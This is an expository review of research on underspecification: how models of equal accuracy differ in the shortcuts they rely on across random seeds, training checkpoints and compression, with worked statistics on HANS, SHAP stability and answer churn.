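Hospitals order blood tests on a schedule that depends partly on ward rounds and staffing. The timing of a test can therefore predict illness without reflecting anything in the patient's body, and it may stop predicting illness in another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time of day throughout each patient's record. In a second version, they also deleted blood tests not directly related to kidney injury. Performance fell, and the copies differed more from one another. In a pair of copies that differed only in seed, the edits changed one copy's risk estimates far more than the other's. Most of the decisions that flipped in one copy did not flip in the other.

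The edits also remove some real medical information, since kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests are partly informative. But in a preliminary trial, a model that never received the time stamps did as well on ordinary test data. The models did not need the time of day to perform well, and how much each one used it depended on the seed.

With text, a researcher can test what a model relies on by changing a single word. D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is first pretrained to fill in missing words in a large body of text, then fine-tuned on a particular task. The researchers pretrained five copies from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task.

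One task was to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. All 100 models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for reliance on gender, the researchers computed a gap for each profession, for example

sim(woman, nurse) − sim(man, nurse),

where each word stands for a short sentence such as "a nurse is walking". A model that ignores gender should have a gap of zero on average. The researchers then correlated the gaps with the percentage of women in each profession in US labor statistics. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. It shows how closely the gaps follow the statistics but not how large they are, so a model with small, regular gaps could also reach 0.7.

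A second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, gave a similar result. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with labor statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. The more accurate models did not depend much more on gender on either task (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08).

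Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, especially on the pronoun task, so some of the difference was already there before fine-tuning. The five pretrained copies also differed by 3.35 points on StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotyped associations. The top six models on its public leaderboard at the time differed by less, even though they varied in size, design and training data. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, and that comparing architectures requires several seeds of each.

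### Word overlap or syntax

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, studied a single shortcut in more detail. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. The models' accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs on average.

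In MNLI, a second sentence that follows from the first often reuses its words. A model can therefore do well either by answering "follows" when the overlap is high or by working out who did what to whom. The test set HANS separates these two strategies. In its word-overlap section, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, whether or not the second sentence follows. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model needs syntax to get both kinds of pair right, because a model that uses overlap alone always answers "follows", which is right for all of the first kind and wrong for all of the second.

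Two other sections of HANS test narrower rules. In one, the second sentence of each pair is an unbroken stretch of the first, such as "the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced". In the other, the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, such as the clause "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

On word-overlap pairs where the second sentence does follow, every model scored at least 93%. On pairs where it does not, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%, so even the best models did little better than a coin toss. On the simplest of these pairs, in which subject and object trade places, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. The runs therefore differed in how heavily they relied on overlap, not in whether they had mastered syntax.

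A higher threshold for answering "follows" in the higher-scoring models cannot explain most of the spread. Suppose a model gets 98% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones right, and its internal scores for both kinds follow bell curves of equal width. If its threshold rose enough for it to get 55% of the false cases right, its accuracy on the true ones would fall to about 61%, but every model tested got at least 93% of the true cases right.

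Some failures hardly varied between models. None of the models scored above 4% on pairs like "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor". The data seems to have forced this failure, but the experiment cannot establish that because all the runs shared one pretrained model, which may have been biased so strongly toward the wrong answer that changing the seed made little difference.

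D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five pretrained models and found that the pretraining seed mattered here too. Accuracy on MNLI and on HANS had a rank correlation of only 0.07. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated, except where the tests targeted the same weakness. A developer who picks the copy that does best on HANS should not expect it to handle negation or misspelled words better.

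### Separate regions of the loss surface

The 100 models could differ by degrees, or they could fall into distinct groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups in the weights of the same MNLI models. One can picture a model's weights as a position on a landscape and its loss as the height at that point. To compare models A and B, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

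θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1,

and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI data. If A and B lie in the same valley, the mixtures do about as well as the originals. If a ridge separates them, the loss rises in between. The height of the ridge is the largest value of

L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

Juneja and colleagues defined the distance between two models as the highest ridge on any stretch of the line, and used these distances to sort the models into two clusters. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the word-overlap pairs where "follows" is wrong, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. The smaller cluster treats a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The larger cluster is more sensitive to syntax, but this leads to a different shortcut, as its models were more likely to assume that a complete clause within the first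 sentence must be true.

The clusters differed slightly in ordinary accuracy. The smaller one averaged 83.9% on MNLI and the larger one 84.4%, a gap of two and a half standard deviations. On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, the ordinary validation score separated the clusters more sharply than the special test set did. Accuracy may therefore contain a faint signal of the difference, but a developer who saw one model score half a point below another would have little reason to suspect that it ignores word order. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, ordinary accuracy did not reveal the difference. One of 48 models lay apart from the rest, yet its ordinary score was almost the same as their average (0.600 against 0.601), and it scored higher on sentences from new sources (0.576 against 0.537).

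Longer fine-tuning did not merge the clusters. On the duplicate-question task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. It may therefore be possible to predict a model's rule before training ends. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared the internal activations of McCoy's ten best and ten worst models on HANS, again using only MNLI data. The two groups diverged mainly in the last quarter of the layers. Both methods detect a difference between models without any HANS sentences, but researchers needed HANS to identify what the difference was.

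### Comparing explanations instead of behavior

A behavioral probe requires someone to suspect a particular feature. Feature attributions cover all the features at once, so some researchers compare the attributions of equally accurate models instead. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three seeds each. He kept the test cases on which all five models gave the same answer, about 68% on average, and computed SHAP values for every model. In 76.8% of the 93,510 comparisons between two models' explanations of the same case, the models had different sets of top three features.

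This figure is easy to overread because two models count as different if their third and fourth features trade places. By a stricter standard, a rank correlation below 0.5 across all features, 35.4% of comparisons showed disagreement. The models also differed in accuracy, with logistic regression averaging 79.2% and the best tree-based model 82.7%. They gave the same yes-or-no answer for the case being compared, but they could still assign it different probabilities and disagree on other cases.

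Most of the comparisons involve different types of model, not different seeds. Rank correlations averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression. There is a structural reason for this gap. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature j is

w_j (x_j − mean of x_j),

where w_j is the feature's weight, so it depends on no other feature. A tree-based model can respond to combinations, such as education together with experience, and SHAP divides the credit for a combination among its members. On a dataset about income, the tree-based model XGBoost mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest for the same people. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would raise a concern about the second model and perhaps not the first.

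Thackshanaramana also compared XGBoost models that differed only in seed, and their explanations matched perfectly. He concludes that randomness in training did not cause the disagreement. More likely, the explanations matched because XGBoost's default settings use no randomness, so retraining with a new seed returns the same model. When he compared neural networks with each other, the rank correlation between their explanations fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, compared with 10.0% for tree-based models.

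In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained six models with 20 random seeds each. The models predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air rather than by truck or ship. For each model, they ranked the 47 features by average SHAP value and compared the top five. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both, so lists that share four features score 0.67 and lists that share three score 0.43. Across seeds, gradient-boosted trees averaged 0.80 and a random forest 0.76, but one small neural network averaged only 0.38. Between different types of model, the average was 0.44.

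These numbers reflect more than retraining. Each seed also created a new split into training and test data, and the SHAP values came from a fresh sample of 100 shipments each time. Logistic regression gives some idea of how much this matters, because it has essentially one best fit for a given training set, so only the split and the sampling should change its ranking. Its full rankings had an average correlation of 0.92 across seeds, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree ensembles. But other models may react more strongly to a new split, so the gap does not isolate the effect of retraining.

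Balfaqih and Arief tested the attributions by replacing each model's five top-ranked features with their average values. The predicted probability changed by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. This supports the conclusion that the top-ranked features matter to the model they describe. Balfaqih and Arief go further and conclude that the disagreements between models are real and do not come from the explanation method, which the test does not establish. To show that two models rely on different features, one would also have to replace model A's top features in model B and check that B's predictions change less.

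### Noise from the explanation method

The main objection to these comparisons is that SHAP can give two different explanations of a single model. To calculate a feature's contribution, SHAP needs the model's output when some features are missing. It fills the gaps with values from other cases, known as background data. If S is the set of features that keep their real values, the calculation uses

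v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_rest)],

the average output when a random background case Z supplies the rest. Using all the training data as background is expensive, so analysts usually draw a small sample, and another sample gives other SHAP values.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured this noise in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). They held the trained model and the input fixed and computed the explanation five times, each time with 100 new background cases. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, a neural network's top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases each, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. Explanations may be less stable on the borrower data because several features have similar SHAP values, so small errors change their order. High-confidence predictions did not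 reliably have more stable explanations.

The researchers also compared this noise with the effect of retraining. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did on the smaller datasets, but less on the larger ones. A study that explains each model only once on a large dataset could therefore report sampling noise as a change in reliance.

The objection does not apply equally to all the evidence. An exact version of SHAP exists for tree-based models, and when Thackshanaramana ran it ten times on the same input, the results were identical, so the disagreement between his tree-based models must come from the models themselves. Balfaqih and Arief used a sampling version. It matched the exact values almost perfectly for logistic regression, but there was no such check for their neural networks. They also condensed the background data to 25 representative cases.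 Hwang and colleagues found that this kind of condensing makes repeated runs agree better, but on the borrower data the top three features usually differed noticeably from those found with the full training data. Behavioral probes such as HANS avoid the problem because they use only the model's answers.

A study can separate noise in the explanations from differences between the models. It should use the same training data and test cases for all models, and explain each model several times with new background samples to measure how often two explanations of one model disagree. It should then retrain the model while keeping the background sample and any other random choices in the explanation fixed, so that the remaining disagreement comes from the models. A study that changes the model and the background sample together cannot separate the two sources of disagreement. If the top feature changed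 in 50% of its comparisons, but also in 43% when the same model was explained twice, most of that disagreement would occur even if the models were identical.

How much runs appear to disagree also depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement between runs with a baseline, the disagreement between partly randomized explanations. Almost no pair of runs on the borrower data exceeded this baseline when they used the ordinary distance between two sets of SHAP values. But between 10% and 65% of pairs exceeded it when they used the overlap of the top three features, depending on the model and the sampling method. Since people mostly read explanations as ranked lists, the second measure is closer to what they would notice.

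Even with the noise removed, SHAP values need not show how a model responds near a given input, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved. A difference that remains after all these controls is a good reason to change the feature in both models and compare their outputs.

### Larger models and models in use

Evidence on whether more pretraining reduces the variation is mixed. BiT, which was pretrained on 300 million extra images, varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs. It varied more on photographs with changed contrast, but the ResNet copies had little room to vary on those because they got only 9% right. Juneja and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but trained for longer. Its copies did much better on the HANS word-overlap pairs and did not form clear clusters. Longer pretraining may therefore weaken a particular shortcut and so reduce the differences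 between copies.

Both of these experiments varied only the fine-tuning, but the five BERT models from D'Amour and colleagues show that the pretraining seed matters too. Each of those models had 340 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. A developer who can afford to pretrain a very large model only once cannot tell which of its behaviors another seed would have changed.

Changing the seed also produces only a few of the models that a pipeline could return, because developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per training step. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) sought a wider range of models by training several together and penalizing them for responding to the same changes in the input. On questions about photographs, three of the resulting models gave identical answers to most training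 and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image. The experiment shows that such models can fit the same data, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce them.

These experiments don't estimate how many deployed models rely on an unsound feature. The researchers picked tasks and probes where they already suspected a shortcut, and a developer may test several copies before releasing one. The finding that 12 of 100 models were blind to word order applies to one version of BERT with one fine-tuning recipe. Estimating the number for deployed models would require a representative sample of them and a suitable probe for each.

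## Checkpoint studies: changes of rule during one training run

A checkpoint study follows a single training run to find when a difference arose, whereas comparing finished models shows only that they differ. Researchers save copies of the model at intervals and test each one for held-out accuracy and for reliance on a particular feature. If accuracy holds steady between two checkpoints while reliance changes, the basis for the model's decisions has changed. Both copies come from the same seed and the same data, so only the extra training can explain the change.

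Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, tracked BERT this way during fine-tuning on sentence pairs. Accuracy on the standard test sets was stable from checkpoint to checkpoint, while accuracy on HANS and on a test of numerical reasoning fluctuated widely. The main reason lies in how test items relate to one another. If c_i is 1 when the model gets item i right and 0 otherwise, then for n items

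Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) [Σ Var(c_i) + Σ Cov(c_i, c_j)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different items. On the unstable tests the second sum dominates, because many items resemble one another and the answers to them flip together. A large swing on a probe can therefore come from a small change in the model, repeated over many similar sentences.

### From the largest number to the sum

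Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, built a task with two known candidate rules. Each input is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the model has to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut is to classify the largest number instead. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 6, both rules give "even". If the 5 is changed to a 4, the sum becomes odd but the largest number is still even.

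The training set has 16,384 lists, and the shortcut gives the right answer on a chosen share of them, r. The two test sets have 2,048 lists each. The shortcut is always right on the first and always wrong on the second, so a model that follows it scores 100% and 0%, while a model that adds the numbers scores 100% on both. A model that guesses would score about 50%, so a score near zero on the second set is a clear sign that the model is following the shortcut.

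Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for 15,000 passes through the data (epochs). With r at 90%, they trained a model with two layers and two attention heads per layer 30 times, using a different random seed each time. (An attention head determines how much the model draws on each part of the input.) The models learned the shortcut almost at once. Their accuracy was near perfect on inputs where the shortcut works and fell towards zero on inputs where it fails. Then, after a few hundred to over 10,000 epochs, accuracy on the inputs where the shortcut fails began to climb, and it reached 100% in 23 of the 30 runs. Accuracy on the other inputs stayed near perfect throughout, apart from brief dips.

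Which accuracy stayed flat matters here:

| Test set | Following the shortcut | Following the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut always right | about 100% | about 100% |
| Shortcut always wrong | about 0% | 100% |
| Same mix as training (90% and 10%) | about 90% | about 100% |

A developer who had set aside a random part of the training data would have seen accuracy rise by about ten points. Accuracy stays flat only on the test set without exceptions, so this is not a case of flat in-distribution accuracy. The rise is 1 − r, where r is the share of lists on which the shortcut works. If the shortcut worked on 99% of lists, the rise would be one point, but the model would also have far fewer exceptions to learn from.

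The switch also shows in the attention heads. At the end of training, the runs that had found the sum rule put an average of 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% for the runs that had not. This measure separated the two groups without exception, even though Chou and Hoang took it on a list where the shortcut gives the right answer. However, they used one fixed list, and they knew which number to watch.

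Another internal measure was less useful for predicting the switch. Chou and Hoang looked for heads that help on both test sets and whose activations on one set can replace those on the other. At least one such head formed in all 30 runs, including the seven that never learned the sum rule. Identifying one also requires the test set on which the shortcut fails, and testing on that set is enough to detect the switch.

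### Why the shortcut might give way

Chou and Hoang propose a mechanism based on gradients, which set the direction and size of each training step. With the usual classification loss, the size of an example's gradient at the model's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Early on, 90% of the examples favor the shortcut. Once the model answers those confidently, their gradients almost vanish, while the remaining 10%, which the model gets confidently wrong, still produce large gradients. Chou and Hoang call this shortcut saturation. They propose that the model can then learn the sum rule from these exceptions, provided it has enough capacity.

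The success rates fit this account. The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, that reached 100% where the shortcut fails.

| Share of training lists where the shortcut works | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

At 50%, the shortcut carries no information, so it never saturates, and none of the larger models found the sum rule. At 90%, the gradient from exceptions in the larger models ended up, on average, 16.8 times as large as the gradient from the other lists.

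That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Training comes to rest when the pulls of the two groups cancel:

0.9 g_c + 0.1 g_e = 0,

where g_c is the average gradient on lists that fit the shortcut and g_e the average on exceptions. This happens when g_e is nine times as large as g_c and points the opposite way. The one-layer, one-head models, which never left the shortcut, ended with a ratio of 8.8 and almost exactly opposite gradients. So a ratio of nine is also what a stuck model would show. Only the excess above nine sets the larger models apart, and Chou and Hoang think the reorganization inside the model produces that excess, which would make it a result of the switch and not its cause. They describe their evidence as correlational and leave direct interventions to future work.

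Some of their other experiments limit the account further. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, all ten of the larger models found the sum rule even at 50%, so saturation isn't always necessary. In a harder version, where the model had to give the remainder when the sum was divided by 3, a one-layer model succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, and no two-layer model succeeded in more than 8.

### Runs that fell back

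Models can also switch back to the shortcut. Weight decay is a training setting that steadily shrinks a model's weights towards zero. When Chou and Hoang raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 larger models still reached 100% accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails. But 15 of those 21 then fell back to near-shortcut performance, while the other 6 kept the sum rule.

Some runs with the weaker setting regressed too. A run counts as a success if it reaches 100% at any logged epoch, so the 23 successes out of 30 include any runs that found the sum rule and later lost it. A one-layer, two-head model came close to 100%, getting 99.95% of the exceptions right around epoch 2,400, but later got only 3% right. A developer who keeps the last checkpoint may therefore get the shortcut from a run that had already found something better, and a test set without exceptions would not help in choosing between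 the two.

### Rules for sentences the model has not seen

In-distribution accuracy is flat in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The correct, hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The two rules agree on every training question and every ordinary test question, because the first auxiliary there is also the main one. The probe uses sentences where the rules differ, on which the linear rule scores 0% and the hierarchical rule 100%.

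All the models reached 100% on the ordinary test, with similar loss curves. On the original version of the data, every run dropped to 0% on the probe once its training loss had levelled off, which means that it was following the linear rule. After that the runs parted. Some moved to the hierarchical rule, while others swung back and forth for the rest of training. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by total variation, the average change in probe accuracy between neighboring checkpoints:

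TV = (1/T) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|.

Checkpoints were saved every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps, so T is about 150. A single switch from 0% to 100% gives a TV of about 0.007, and a run that alternates between 30% and 70% at every checkpoint gives 0.4.

The training questions fit both rules equally well, so something else had to push the models towards one of them. The models were also trained to copy statements, some with a clause in the middle of the main sentence, like "who doesn't sing" above, and others with a clause at the end. When no statements had the clause in the middle, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When nearly all the statements were of one kind, most runs settled on the rule that kind favoured. With a more even mix, more runs stayed unstable, and those that settled could end at either 0% or 100%.

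The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also affected stability. With fewer than five structures, runs were stable because the models memorized the structures, but they followed neither rule consistently on the probe. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models usually settled on a rule.

### Drift in the attributions

A developer without a suitable probe might watch for instability in a model's attributions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on two tasks. One task was to judge whether a film review is positive, and the other was to judge whether a sentence answers a question. After each epoch he scored every token (a word or part of a word) in 500 fixed validation examples by gradient times input, a simple form of feature attribution. Drift is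 the change in the ranking of tokens since the previous epoch,

D_t = average of (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the rank correlation between an example's attributions at epochs t − 1 and t. The stabilization point is the first epoch at which the average of D_t and D_{t+1} is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

It came at epoch 3 for both models, on both tasks and with all three seeds. Average accuracy was then 0.2 to 1.0 points below its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions settle early, while accuracy is still rising slowly.

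But the rule picks epoch 3 in any five-epoch run where drift falls steadily. Five epochs yield four drift values, D_2 to D_5. If they keep falling, their median is (D_3 + D_4)/2, which is also the average that the rule computes for epoch 3. The average for epoch 2 is higher because D_2 is larger than D_4. For example, with drifts of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, the median is 0.25, and the averages for epochs 2 and 3 are 0.4 and 0.25. The agreement between runs therefore shows little more than that drift declined.

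Dhayalkar then planted a shortcut by putting a marker that corresponded to the label in front of 80% of the training examples. The stabilization point was again epoch 3 in every run, so it did not distinguish models with the shortcut from models without it. We would expect this because drift measures whether attributions are changing, and a model that settles on a shortcut has stable attributions. Some of Qin and colleagues' runs were likewise perfectly stable at 0%.

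The share of attribution that fell on the planted marker revealed the shortcut. This share rose and peaked near epoch 3 in the runs Dhayalkar plots, but he had to know what the marker was to compute it. The problem also showed up in ordinary accuracy on the validation examples, which had no markers. The models trained with markers peaked between 1.3 and 4.4 points lower on these examples than the models trained without markers. Validation data drawn from the same source as the training data would have contained the markers and might have hidden this loss.

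### Splitting a smooth loss curve

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) analyzes the loss, so researchers don't have to choose a feature in advance. A loss curve averages over many examples, so it can hide abrupt improvements that happen at different times on different examples. The curve for a single example can also be smooth, because that example may depend on several skills. The paper's method, POLCA, therefore splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in the model's weights.

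Suppose the weights move from θ_t to θ_{t+1} between two measurements. To a first approximation, the change in the loss on example x due to movement along direction b is

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩.

The first factor is the slope of the loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. POLCA adds a correction for curvature and uses the directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. Adding up the changes gives each example a separate curve for each direction. The researchers then group examples with similarly shaped curves and look for what the examples in each group have in common.

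One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answers' digits by their ordinary loss curves separated units from tens and hundreds, but did not isolate the cases in which the model has to carry a 1. In the best of these groups, 51% of the digits involved a carry. The best POLCA group reached 97%, which shows that the method can isolate carrying, but not that most of its groups are as pure. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 35.5% of the POLCA groups still showed a sudden improvement, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

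For a larger model of 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues had to inspect the groups to label them, and for addition they already knew which skills to look for. The transitions they found were gains in skill, and they did not test whether POLCA can detect a model replacing a sound rule with a shortcut, which might show up differently. POLCA also needs very frequent checkpoints, one every 20 steps for the addition model, which would take a lot of storage and computation for a large model.

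### Timing, order and scale

Checkpoints show when a model's rule changed and in which direction. If a 15,000-epoch run ends on the shortcut, the final model cannot show whether it ever followed the sum. If it did, a developer could recover an earlier checkpoint. Otherwise, the developer would have to change the data or the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that following a model through training also lets developers step in before an unwanted behavior sets in. To do that, developers need some warning. In a small experiment on digit images with a planted colored pixel, Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, found that training logs could be used to predict a coming gap between accuracy with and without the pixel.

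The order of events can also suggest a cause, which researchers can test by intervening in training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that during BERT's pretraining, attention heads that focus on grammatically related words appeared abruptly, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. When the researchers penalized this kind of attention from the start, the jump did not occur. The parity study included no intervention of this kind. However, the penalty also made the model worse at predicting words in general, so it may have done other damage. The loss also fell steeply while these heads were forming, so an ordinary metric would have shown that something was happening.

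The clearest examples of a change of rule come from small synthetic tasks, where researchers can write down both rules and construct inputs on which they give different answers. Chou and Hoang's models read five numbers, and Qin and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 72 words. There is also some evidence from much larger models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. Accuracy on this test was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while the training loss and scores on common benchmarks stayed stable.

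Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for the swings. One more training step hardly changed the answers, so the swings were not step-to-step noise. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. The researchers suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data influence which prevail, but they did not identify the circuits. The swings were also fairly specific to the prompts. A checkpoint that followed the shallow pattern on one dataset often did not follow it on another of the same type, although the larger models were more consistent. OLMo3's behavior was therefore unstable at full scale, but the evidence that it switched from one general rule to another is weaker than in the parity and question tasks.

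## Before-and-after studies of updated and compressed models

Developers rarely leave a finished model alone. They retrain it on newer data, replace it with the next version or compress it to make it cheaper to run, and they usually check the result by comparing two benchmark scores. Let b be the share of test items that break, meaning that the old model got them right and the new one gets them wrong. Let h be the share that heal, going from wrong to right. Then

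change in accuracy = h − b,

churn = h + b.

A one-point gain in accuracy can come from 1% of items changing from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or from 11% changing from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Churn, the share of items that change in either direction, equals 2b plus the change in accuracy, where b is the share that change from right to wrong.

### Flips in compressed language models

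In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured churn in compressed language models and called the changed answers flips. They mostly studied quantization, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the mildest scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused almost no flips. When the researchers pruned individual weights instead, flips rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

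Quantization corrects many wrong answers, even though on a question with four options any change to a right answer makes it wrong and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama2-70B, a model from Meta, the margin on the MMLU exam benchmark averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantization changes the probabilities slightly, which mostly reverses close decisions, and more of those are wrong to begin with. One 4-bit version of this model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original had answered 60% of questions correctly, 3.0% of all questions would go from right to wrong, and the model would change its wrong answer on another 5.3%. Accuracy would then stay level if 57%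 of those changed wrong answers became right. Random changes would correct only one in three, but a model's second choice is often better than a random guess.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) looked for the same pattern in published item-by-item results. The study made 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, with models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model answered 198 questions from one MMLU subject. It got 34 items (17.17%) wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong, so its score was unchanged even though about a third of the results differed.

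Exact ties like this are more likely on small tests. The case also comes from a group of older compressions by volunteers, where median churn was 13.7%, compared with 4.8% in newer ones from a single vendor. Accuracy also changed less in the newer group, so churn was about five times the change in accuracy in both groups. Singh could include only models whose results someone had chosen to publish, so these numbers don't represent compression in general.

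### How many test items are enough

Churn also determines how large a test must be to show that two models are equally accurate. Each item adds −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between their scores. If the true difference is zero, the variance per item equals the churn c. To show that the difference is smaller than a margin m, Singh calculates the number of items as

n = c(z₁ + z₂)² / m², with z₁ = 1.6449 and z₂ = 0.8416.

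The first constant keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent at or below 5%. The second sets the chance of correctly declaring them equivalent when they are.

Singh applied the formula to two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, made with the quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ. Both versions answered the same 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Averaged over five random draws of the sample text that each method uses for calibration, they scored 74.28% and 73.70%. Underneath that gap of 0.58 points, 9.12% of items were right only with GPTQ and 8.54% only with AWQ, a churn of 17.66%. For a margin of 2 points,

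n = 0.1766 × 2.4865² / 0.02² ≈ 2,730.

The full GSM8K test set has only 1,319 problems, which is too few for this claim. The required number would rise to about 5,950 if the calculation treated the two versions' results as independent samples, ignoring that both answered the same problems.

Even 2,730 is too low for the 80% chance of success Singh intends. Showing equivalence requires two tests, one to show that the second model is not much worse and one to show that it is not much better. When the true difference is zero, z₂ = 0.8416 gives each test an 80% chance of passing, but the two tests fail on different occasions, so both pass only 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing both requires z₂ = 1.2816, which raises the number to about 3,780.

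Few developers do this calculation. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance, and none released the item-by-item results needed to compute churn on those tasks. Small differences in score between compression methods are also unreliable. In five of eight comparisons between GPTQ and AWQ, using a new sample of calibration text was enough to change which method scored higher.

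### Successive versions of commercial models

Users of a commercial model often get a new version without choosing what changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares successive versions of Google's and OpenAI's smaller models on the same task with the same prompt. The models graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as right if it exactly matched a human assessor's.

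| Update | Right grades, 2019 queries | Right grades, 2020 queries | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |

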